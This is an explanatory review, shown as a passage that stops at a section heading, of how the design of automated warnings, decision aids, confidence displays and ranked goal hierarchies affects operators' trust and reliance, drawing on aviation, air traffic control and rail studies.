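# Automated warnings, ranked goals and predicted consequences: how their design affects operators' trust

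## Warning systems, decision aids and what it means to trust them

A warning system, such as those in airliners, power plants, ships and hospital wards, monitors a process and alerts the operator when something needs attention. A decision aid recommends or compares actions and leaves the choice to the operator. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), for example, students used a program called the Recommender, which proposed one of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. It was right three-quarters of the time, and the students could accept its proposal or send the other vehicle.

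Modern equipment often both warns operators and helps them decide what to do. A cockpit display may sound a chime, name the failed part and list the steps to take in order, and some designs also predict what will happen if the crew acts or does nothing. Each addition gives operators more information to use, but also more to take on trust. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long examined when operators trust such systems and when they should. Predictions make this question more important because they might help an operator tell good advice from bad, or might only make all advice more persuasive.

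### One fault, from sensor to action

Airliners move their control surfaces, landing gear and brakes with hydraulic systems, in which pumps drive pressurized fluid through pipes. They carry more than one, so losing one is serious but survivable. In *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck*, a study for NASA, Berman, Kochan and colleagues (2017) traced 23 failure conditions through the alerting systems of five airliner types. One was a complete loss of fluid from the most critical hydraulic system in cruise.

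If a pipe splits and the fluid drains away, a sensor registers the falling pressure and a computer compares the reading with a threshold that the designers chose. Crossing the threshold does not always produce an alert. If the pressure fell because an engine failed and its pump stopped turning, the computer may show a single engine-failure message, which engineers call an umbrella message, instead of separate messages for the pump, the generator and other affected equipment. Designers also block some alerts in phases of flight when distracting the crew would be more dangerous than the fault. For example, a caution light for a minor air-conditioning fault may stay off once the aircraft passes 80 knots on its take-off run.

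In cruise, with both engines running, the warning system does not suppress the hydraulic alert. A light comes on in front of the pilots, with a chime on most aircraft types, and a line of text or a labelled lamp identifies the fault. One pilot keeps flying while the other works through the checklist for that failure, typically confirming the pressure and fluid quantity, switching off a pump that has no fluid left to move, and noting which equipment no longer works. When landing, the crew may have to lower the gear by another method or allow for weaker brakes.

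The pilots could have noticed the leak without an alert, since the needle on the pressure gauge was falling throughout. Berman and colleagues call such a sign a cue, meaning something that carries information about the aircraft but that the manufacturer did not design to attract attention. Cues are important to the study of trust because pilots can check an alert against them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects an alert to attract the crew's attention, inform them of the condition and, in modern systems, advise them of possible actions. It sets out these functions in *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for manufacturers that it still lists as active. In the hydraulic case, the chime attracts attention, the text describes the condition and the checklist gives the actions. Any of these can fail while the others work. For example, a crew may hear the chime but misread the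 message, or read it correctly but open the wrong checklist. The FAA therefore wants test programmes to verify that each alert leads the crew to the correct procedure.

### Warning, caution and advisory

The FAA certification rule *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, in force since January 2011, sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about them and how soon they must act.

| Category | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Colour |
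|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Soon, but not at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Advisories normally use one sense and cannot be green, because green usually marks a normal condition. The previous rule, which dated from February 1977 and which the FAA had never amended, prescribed separate coloured lights. In certification, "alert" is the general term and "warning" is only one of the three categories, although what people ordinarily call a warning system issues all three.

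When a Boeing 737 loses a hydraulic system, the amber master caution light comes on. The pilots need to know immediately, but they have time to find a checklist. Time-critical warnings, such as those for rising terrain or windshear (a sudden change in the wind), don't leave time for that. Each needs its own voice message or tone and its own display in front of each pilot. These warnings have no checklist because pilots are trained to respond without one.

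When several alerts occur at once, the normal order of priority is time-critical warnings, other warnings, cautions and then advisories. Finer rankings sometimes cut across these categories. The FAA's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013) reproduces a 23-rank scheme for terrain-warning equipment. In it, the callout of V1, the speed beyond which a crew is committed to take-off, counts only as information but ranks fifth, one place above the engine-failure warning. Presumably a crew needs to know whether they can still stop before they can respond sensibly to a failed engine.

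The FAA distinguishes false alerts, which occur when the alerting system itself fails, for example because of a broken sensor, from nuisance alerts, which a working system produces when the circumstances do not call for them. The agency warns that frequent alerts of either kind lower the crew's confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert, especially when the real fault is rare.

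### Message screens and checklists

How pilots get from an alert to the right checklist depends on the aircraft. The Boeing 737 Next Generation has an older style of alerting, with no central message screen. The master caution lights up, and a labelled lamp near it, such as "FLT CONT" for flight controls, directs the pilots to part of the overhead panel. There another amber light marks the specific failure. The pilots then look up the procedure in a Quick Reference Handbook, traditionally a paper book organised by type of failure.

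On the Airbus A320, the Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM) presents failures on two screens in the middle of the instrument panel. The upper screen shows the title of the failure with the required actions beneath it, and the lower one shows a diagram of the affected system. Each action disappears from the list once the crew has done it. Finally, the pilots turn to a status page, which lists the equipment they have lost and any changes to the landing approach.

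The equivalent on the Boeing 777 is the Engine Indication and Crew Alerting System (EICAS), which groups messages by severity, with the newest at the top of each group. The procedures are in a separate electronic checklist, which a pilot opens on another screen with a button. Completed steps turn green and stay in view. When several failures occur at once, the 777's pilots choose from a list of checklists sorted only by severity, whereas the A320's designers have already fixed which failure comes first.

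### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling or an action. A climber can trust a rope by feeling sure it will hold her or by putting her weight on it. Research on automation calls the attitude trust and the action reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Operators rely on a system when they depend on it in what they do, whatever their questionnaire answers.

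Lee and See found that some authors define trust differently, either as a willingness to be vulnerable or as the state of vulnerability itself. If a definition of trust already includes reliance, nobody can investigate whether trust leads to reliance. Lee and See instead adopt a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude. Workload, the operator's confidence in her own skill, the time available and the effort of engaging the automation can all affect whether she acts on that trust. A pilot may trust an autopilot and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

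Operators can rely on a warning system in two ways, which Meyer distinguished in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means responding to an alert. Reliance on silence means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, as when a pilot stops glancing at the hydraulic gauge because no light is on. (Meyer calls this simply "reliance", a word others use for dependence of every sort.) Cockpit design encourages reliance on silence, since many manufacturers aim for what pilots call a dark and quiet flight deck, with no light or sound while every system works normally.

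Complying with alerts and relying on their absence are separate but not independent responses. In *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2013) varied the accuracy of both alerts and silence. The accuracy of silence did not affect compliance, but the accuracy of alerts also affected reliance on silence. An operator who has had many false alarms may therefore respond differently even when there is no alert. These effects appeared in participants' response times and in how much evidence they demanded before acting, but not in their own estimates of confidence.

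### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is useful only so far as it fits the system. Lee and See call this fit calibration, meaning that trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Trust also has resolution, which is how much it changes when the system's cap 
ability changes. If an aid improves from 60 to 95 per cent correct but a pilot's trust rating rises only from 5 to 5.5 out of 7, the resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function. A pilot might sensibly trust the engine-fire alert but doubt the cargo smoke detector, which dust or moisture can set off. A single trust score for the whole alerting system would hide that difference.

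Overtrust and distrust are attitudes, while misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997, are failures in behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead operators to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and false alarms are a common cause. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit the equipment offered. For decision aids, Tatasciore and colleagues define misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice, which allows both to be counted.

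### Why ratings and actions need separate measures

Two pilots might receive the same hydraulic caution and respond differently. The first rated her trust in the alerting system six out of seven on a questionnaire, but she still reads the pressure gauge and the fluid quantity before touching a switch, because procedure requires it and the wrong switch could disable a working system. The second had three nuisance cautions last month and rated his trust two out of seven. He still goes straight to the checklist every time and does what it prescribes, because ignoring a real leak would be far worse than wasting a few minutes. He depends on the alert more than she does, even though he reports trusting the system less.

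People like the first pilot also work in railway control rooms. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced British signallers working with a system that sets train routes automatically. They coded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, then gave them a trust questionnaire. Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the system than those who intervened most. The time they spent monitoring ranged from 16 to 73 per cent and had no detectable connection with trust. The comparison included only 19 signallers, so it could have missed a weak link. Even so, intervening and monitoring are different behaviours, and a measure of one can't substitute for a measure of the other.

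In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty military aviators simulated flying tasks with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. The type of task affected how often they handed work over unprompted, and a heavier workload made them more likely to accept the system's prompts.

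Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the wider literature is consistent with this result. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found that, on average, people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

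Because of that difference in pace, an experimenter who adds predictions to a decision aid and collects only ratings may find a large gain in trust and assume a similar change in behaviour, when behaviour has changed much less or not at all. Logging only behaviour is not enough to measure trust either, because participants may follow the advice more often because the display saves them time, or may have chosen the same action anyway. High ratings can also come from agreement alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises the case of a user who trusts a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

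Neither measure can show whether trust is well placed unless the aid is sometimes wrong. If it never errs during the experiment, operators who accept its advice blindly produce the same record as those who judge it carefully. Counting accepted good advice and rejected bad advice separately therefore helps, because a display can increase the first without changing the second.

Operators also need a way to find out when the aid was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued consistently for either right or wrong answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded participants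 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent. A pilot who doubts the caution can get this kind of feedback by looking at the pressure gauge, at least for a fault like the hydraulic leak.

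## False alarms and wrong advice

Warning systems sometimes give false alarms or miss real problems, and decision aids sometimes recommend the wrong action. Each error gives operators a reason to trust the equipment less, but it is hard to judge how much less, because even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alerts.

### How likely an alert is to be true

If a hazard is present on 1 landing approach in 10,000, there are 100 hazards in a million approaches. A warning system that detects 99 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1 safe approach in 1,000 would detect 99 of them, but it would also sound on about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe approaches. Crews would therefore hear about 1,099 alerts, of which only 99, or 9 per cent, would be true.

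Statisticians call the share of alerts that are true the positive predictive value. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives it as

P(hazard | alert) = P(alert | hazard) × P(hazard) ÷ [P(alert | hazard) × P(hazard) + P(alert | no hazard) × P(no hazard)]

where the vertical bar means "given". With the figures above, this is 0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999), or 0.09.

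Better detection barely changes the result, because even if the system caught every hazard, only 9.1 per cent of its alerts would be true. Cutting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 safe approaches would raise that share to about 50 per cent. The frequency of the hazard, or base rate, matters just as much. If 1 approach in 100 were hazardous, 91 per cent of the original system's alerts would be true. An aid can therefore seem much more trustworthy in a simulator, where experimenters make faults common, than it would in service. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the detector is sensitive and seldom raises a false alarm.

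In the example, a crew has much more reason to trust the system's silence than any particular alert. The system stays silent on almost 999,000 approaches and is wrong on only one of them. Although the crew has good reason to doubt an alert, they would be unwise to ignore it, because it raises the probability of a hazard from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11, which is high enough to justify checking the instruments.

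### Moving the threshold

In signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a signal from noise, two properties determine an alerting system's errors. Sensitivity is how well the system's readings distinguish hazardous cases from safe ones, and improving it takes better sensors or software. The threshold is the reading at which the alert sounds, and designers can set it freely. If sensitivity stays the same, lowering the threshold catches more hazards but produces more false alarms.

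The table below shows what happens in a million approaches if the designers of the system in the example move its threshold. It assumes that readings from safe approaches and from hazardous ones form two bell curves of the same width.

| Threshold | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10 | 18 | 84% |
| As in the example | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Lower | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% |

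Moving from the middle row to the bottom one prevents about one miss per million approaches and adds some 9,000 false alarms. Designers of safety equipment often accept this kind of trade-off. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which systems sound an alarm at the slightest deviation from normal so that they miss as few critical events as possible, and most of their alarms are false.

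In *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, Colcombe (2006) explains that a hazard's rarity favours a high alert threshold, because almost every extra alert will be false, while the consequences of missing the hazard favour a low one. She adds that alerts that predict an event make more errors than alerts that report one. A collision alert could be almost perfectly accurate if it sounded just before impact, but by then the pilot could do nothing. An earlier alert gives the pilot time to turn away, but it can prove wrong if the wind shifts or the other pilot changes course.

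Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested how changing an alert's threshold affects its users. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small traffic display showed other aircraft. They had to click on any aircraft that would pass within three nautical miles. An automated alert helped them, but it was wrong about 20 of the 80 aircraft in each run. In the first experiment, the alert missed 10 of 46 real conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. In the second, the researchers lowered the threshold, and the alert missed 4 conflicts but raised 16 false alarms.

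The pilots complied less with the alerts when the threshold was lower, but they told conflicts from safe passes more accurately and did better on the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are justified because misses are harmful. They had expected two opposing effects on the joystick task. Fewer misses would let pilots leave the traffic display alone while the system was silent, but more alarms would interrupt them more often. A lower threshold does not reliably free an operator's attention, however. In Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with the same type of display, the interruptions outweighed the benefit, and aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and worse performance on a memory task.

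### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms can lead operators to respond to alerts more slowly or to stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Air traffic control is a good place to look for this effect because its conflict-alert systems, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close together, often give false alerts.

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 conflict alerts that one West African system produced over 11 months in 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that only two were genuine. In 229 cases, the system had failed to merge an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft itself broadcast, so it treated one aircraft as two that were too close together. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft.

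Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they studied an alert before acknowledging it. The other seven suppressed the alarms because there were so many. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these alerts was true, so low trust in them was well calibrated, but a controller who suppresses them all will also suppress the genuine ones. No false or missed alert led to an incident during the period. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers may have compensated by using other, more reliable alerts that warned them of conflicts earlier.

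A high rate of false alarms does not always cause a cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 real-world alerts, 45 per cent of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or answered them late. Controllers had often seen the conflict developing and told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. They relied on the system more when the geometry of a conflict was hard to picture.

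*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which covered en route centres, approach control and towers, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. This is weak evidence that they distrusted the alerts, because controllers can watch the traffic themselves. An operator with no independent view of the hazard, however, can't tell which alerts are safe to ignore.

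### Whether false alarms and misses do separate damage

Meyer's distinction between compliance with alerts and reliance on silence suggests that false alarms and misses should have separate effects. False alarms should make operators slower to respond to alerts, and misses should make them keep checking the instruments when there is no alert. A fully rational operator would behave this way, because a false alarm is no evidence about whether silence can be trusted.

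Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range, a failure that occurred on half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60 per cent of trials. One of these alarms sounded on every failure but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew beforehand which type of error to expect.

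Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, slower than the 0.91 seconds of students with no aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have checked the gauge before answering, but they still reported a failure on 35 per cent of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone alarm, who watched the gauge closely, were misled by only 5 per cent of its misses.

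The researchers measured reliance on silence by looking at joystick errors in the seconds before any alarm or failure, when a student who relied on silence would have been concentrating on the target. The miss-prone group tracked worse than the group with the perfect alarm, as Meyer's distinction predicts. The false-alarm group tracked no better than the miss-prone group, although their alarm never missed a failure. They could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they kept looking at it.

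Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The false-alarm group heard far more alarms, which may have drawn attention to the gauge in general. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have made students think the aid was bad, whatever type of error it made. Students may also have looked at the gauge in advance so they would be ready to judge the next alarm.

Meyer's later visual-scanning experiment counts against the idea that false alarms do more damage than misses only because they are easier to notice. A red or green signal appeared on every trial, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. The accuracy of the red alerts still affected how much participants relied on the green all-clear signal. People may pay more attention to alerts than to all-clear signals. They may also be more afraid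 of failing to act than of acting unnecessarily, in which case any doubt about the system would make them start checking for themselves again.

The traffic-display result seems to conflict with this, because pilots did better on their second task when false alarms increased. But in those experiments the share of alerts that were true fell only from 78 to 72 per cent, and misses became rarer at the same time. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, only 56 per cent of the false-alarm group's alerts were true. Together, these results suggest that misses mainly make operators less willing to rely on the system's silence, while frequent false alarms can make them less willing both to rely on silence and to act on alerts. Dixon and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out a single process in which all errors reduce the same general trust, some more than others.

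Studies of trust ratings are less consistent. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that false alarms have often harmed trust and performance more than misses. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* reports that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do. The consequences of each error probably explain some of the disagreement. If a train's system for detecting people on the track raises a false alarm, the train brakes unnecessarily and is delayed, but a miss could kill someone. A false alarm from a pill-checking system takes a few moments of a pharmacist's time, but a miss may send a patient home with the wrong drug.

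The effect of errors on trust also depends on how obvious they are. The train study cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which misses and false alarms that were equally easy to recognise did similar damage to trust. It also cites work by Huegli and colleagues in which an object detector's mistakes made people perform worse without making them trust it less. Operators may therefore not notice when an aid is harming their performance.

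Drivers' responses to false alarms also vary. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings once these included false alarms, regardless of the system's overall reliability. Other driving-simulator experiments reviewed in the paper found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a critical event.

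### When operators follow wrong advice

An operator who trusts an aid too much makes a different kind of error, called automation bias. The operator follows wrong advice, or misses a problem that the system did not report, because they rely on the system instead of checking for themselves. The danger is greatest when the aid has been reliable for a long time. Colcombe notes that the first miss is the most harmful, since an operator who has never seen the system fail has probably stopped checking the instruments that would reveal the problem. After one such miss, people check more, but some of the bias remains.

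People can follow wrong advice even when they know that an aid is fallible. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid called Caskade on 75 per cent of ordinary trials and on 68 per cent of those in which it was wrong. Participants who rated it as more trustworthy tended to comply more, but the correlation was only 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance. Other factors, such as the effort of working out an answer alone, must account for the rest.

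People who follow wrong advice often enough would do better without the aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a widely used estimate by Wickens and Dixon that this happens when reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. People often keep using such an aid anyway, because it frees mental effort for other tasks. The estimate can only be a rough guide, because the threshold must also depend on how much harm wrong advice does, which depends partly on the form in which the aid gives it.

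### Status and command displays

A status display shows what is wrong and leaves the response to the operator, while a command display shows what to do. For the hydraulic leak, a status display might show the falling pressure and mark the affected system on a diagram, and a command display might show an instruction to switch off the pump. Many cockpit systems do both, but designers of a new aid have to decide which to emphasise.

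A command saves the operator from having to work out how to respond to a diagnosis, but it also gives her less to check. If a status display indicates ice on the wing, a pilot can check whether the aircraft is behaving as though ice were there. If a command display shows only "lower the nose", she must infer the diagnosis before she can compare it with what she sees and feels.

Ice makes the choice especially important. It can build up on the wing or the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) and cause either to stall, which means the airflow breaks away and the surface loses much of its lift. Pilots recover from the two kinds of stall in nearly opposite ways. For a wing stall they lower the nose, and for a tailplane stall they pull back on the controls and raise the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

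Pilots also have difficulty telling which kind of icing is present. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93 per cent of whom said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit, and at night they may see very little of the wing. Bragg and colleagues were developing a system that would use a neural network to estimate, from the aircraft's movements, how far ice had affected its performance and control. If it worked, it would tell pilots something they could not easily find out for themselves, so they would also find it hard to recognise its mistakes.

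### Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment

The psychologists Sarter and Schroeder tested both types of display for this project. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a simulator whose moving base reproduced the shaking that ice can cause in the airframe or controls. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight tailplane ice, and four no ice. The aid's information was correct 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

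Accurate information helped pilots with both the status and command displays. Across both displays, pilots stalled in 18 per cent of icing encounters when the information was accurate and 89 per cent when it was inaccurate, compared with 30 per cent for pilots without an aid. With either display, pilots given inaccurate information performed worse than those without an aid. The loss was greater with commands, and also greater when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk settings unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

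At these stall rates, an aid that is right on 70 per cent of icing encounters would be worse than no aid. The expected stall rate would be 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for pilots with no aid. To break even, the aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time, well above the general estimate of 70 to 75 per cent. This calculation is approximate, because pilots might rely more on an aid that was right more often, which could make its rare errors even harder to catch. The exact percentages are also uncertain, with only nine pilots in each group. But the difference between 30 and 89 per cent is very large, even though the pilots were professionals who could feel the aircraft shaking.

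Unaided pilots stalled less than a third of the time, so they could often work out the right response from cues such as the shaking. Pilots with wrong information had the same cues but apparently gave them too little weight, which is a direct example of automation bias. This bias also explains why wrong commands did more damage than wrong status displays. Pilots with a status display still had to choose a response, which gave them another chance to notice that the diagnosis didn't fit, whereas pilots given a command could follow it without making that choice.

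### The case for commands when seconds count

Despite these results, Bragg and colleagues argue that a command may be better when pilots must respond at once to an urgent problem such as a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. A status display may be better when pilots have more time, or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

The argument depends on how long it takes to turn a diagnosis into an action. Suppose a pilot has five seconds to prevent a stall but needs eight to choose a response from a status display. She would respond too late even if the diagnosis were perfect. A command that was right only 70 per cent of the time would still prevent most stalls if she followed it immediately. If she had a minute to respond, the eight seconds a command might save would matter far less than the chance to catch a wrong diagnosis.

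The consequences of obeying a wrong command also matter. A crew that pulls up in response to a false terrain warning usually loses only some time and fuel, so immediate obedience is sensible even if many of the warnings are false. A stall from ice is just as urgent, but the wrong recovery can make it worse, so Bragg and colleagues' two conditions lead to opposite conclusions. The choice of display then has to depend on how accurate the aid is. The icing experiment dealt with one problem at a time, whereas guidance for several simultaneous faults must also put the actions in a safe order.

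### Telling operators how confident the system is

Pilots who know that an aid is right 70 per cent of the time still can't tell whether it is right on a given approach, so they have as much reason to trust its bad advice as its good advice. A system that estimates how likely it is to be right in each case might help them tell the two apart, and the icing system's design included a display for this purpose.

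McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the idea with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with the icing aid. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated graph showing whether the aid's confidence was high, variable or low.

Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls due to icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more correctly. Reversing a mistaken response is especially valuable in icing, where the first few seconds of a recovery may show whether the diagnosis was right.

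However, the pilots did not use the information perfectly. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that many reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, so they were still following a blanket rule. Some of that advice was correct, and rejecting it was disuse.

Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit when they tested confidence information in the Recommender, the program that proposed vehicles for simulated missions. Of their 131 students, 67 saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each proposal, and the other 64 did not. They knew that the labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and these figures matched how often the proposals were right. (The experiment also varied how much of its reasoning the program displayed, which did not change the result for confidence.)

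| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 88% | 73% |
| With confidence information | 89% | 72% |
| When "highly" confident | 91% | 64% |
| When "somewhat" confident | 87% | 74% |

The students paid attention to the labels. When the program was only somewhat confident, they took about 1.7 seconds longer to reach a correct decision than when it was highly confident, and they were more willing to disagree. They caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its good advice. On average these gains and losses cancelled out, and the students' ability to tell right advice from wrong did not differ significantly between the two labels.

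Even the program's "somewhat confident" proposals were right 60 per cent of the time, so a student who knew nothing else should have accepted all of them. Rejecting all of these proposals and accepting the rest would have led to the right choice on only 65 missions in 100, compared with 75 for a student who always agreed. The confidence labels could help only if they led students to check the doubtful proposals more thoroughly. Students were able to do this, since they had chosen the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time in practice missions without the program. But the low-confidence label made them more sceptical of the proposals without improving their ability to tell which ones were wrong.

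Other attempts to convey degrees of certainty have also had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether blue or orange dots were more numerous. Displaying an aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage did not improve their use of its advice. But Wiczorek and Manzey obtained better results from alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", than from alarms that were only on or off.

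Wickens and Colcombe added a similar middle level to their traffic alerts and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the middle level helped pilots respond faster when the joystick task was easy but slowed them down when it was hard. About half of the middle-level alerts concerned real conflicts, so pilots had to look more closely at the aircraft and judge for themselves. A hard joystick task left them little attention for this.

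The instructor pilots' better results are therefore hard to attribute to confidence information alone. The pilots were experienced, their display changed continuously, and they could feel the physical effects of a wrong response. Perhaps most importantly, they could change their minds. Each mission in the vehicle task ended with a single choice, so a student who accepted bad advice could not correct the mistake. In the simulator, a pilot who had seen the system's confidence fall could try one recovery, watch how the aircraft behaved, and switch to the other if the first failed.

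## Ranking an operator's goals

The pilots in the icing experiments had one problem to solve at a time. When several problems arise together, a crew must also decide which to deal with first, and an aid can help them only if its designers have decided what matters most. A prioritised goal hierarchy breaks goals into subgoals and includes a rule for which goal prevails when two conflict. Pilots learn a short one in training: aviate, navigate, communicate. They first keep the aircraft under control, then work out where it is going, and finally talk on the radio.

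A list of alarms ranked by severity resembles a ranked list of goals, but it ranks only faults that the equipment has detected. If a hydraulic caution comes on during an approach to land and nothing else is wrong, it goes to the top of the message screen because it is the only alarm. The crew's most important goal is still to fly the aircraft down the approach path, but there is no alarm for that goal because the approach is going well.

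A list of tasks is also different from a list of goals. After the hydraulic caution, the tasks might include switching off the pump, lowering the landing gear by another method and telling air traffic control. The crew can finish each of these, but keeping the aircraft under control remains a goal throughout the flight. Goals are the reason for the tasks and determine which of them can wait.

### A branch of an airline pilot's goals

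To find out what information airline pilots need, Endsley, Farley and colleagues (1998), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots*, interviewed two of them over many sessions and had six others review the results. The pilots' overall goal was to get the aircraft to its destination safely, legally, comfortably, on schedule and efficiently. The researchers broke this down into several levels of subgoals. One branch, slightly shortened, looks like this:

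- Select the best path to the destination
  - Assess the flight plan
    - Make sure the flight is safe and legal
      - Avoid obstacles and terrain
      - Avoid restricted airspace
      - Avoid hazardous weather
    - Keep to the schedule with the least fuel and an acceptable ride
      - Establish priorities
      - Assess the route, altitudes and speeds
    - Check that there is enough fuel
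    - Determine the effect of damaged or failed systems

Each subgoal comes with questions the pilot must answer and the information needed to answer them. To avoid hazardous weather, for example, a pilot asks whether the route will meet any, how bad it will be and whether to change course. She needs to know where a storm is heading, whether it is growing and how much to trust the forecast. The hydraulic leak belongs under the last subgoal in the branch, where the pilot asks what changes to the route or procedures the failure requires, so the leak matters for its effect on the rest of the flight.

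Endsley and colleagues state that their analysis assumes no order of priority among the goals, so this hierarchy has no built-in rule for settling conflicts. But they report that the pilots almost always put safety first, followed by legality, and constantly traded service, schedule and efficiency against one another. For example, flying faster may recover a delay but burns more fuel. One of the subgoals is "Establish priorities", because the relative importance of schedule, economy and comfort can differ between flights.

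A goal that currently ranks low can become the most urgent one. Endsley and colleagues cite a DC-8 whose crew found a problem with the landing gear while preparing to land at Portland, Oregon, in December 1978. They circled near the airport to diagnose it. The captain became so absorbed in the problem that he did not recognise how little fuel was left, although his crew had given him indications of it. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Endsley and colleagues conclude that pilots need some awareness of secondary matters at all times, at least so that they notice when one becomes urgent.

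### Linking equipment to goals

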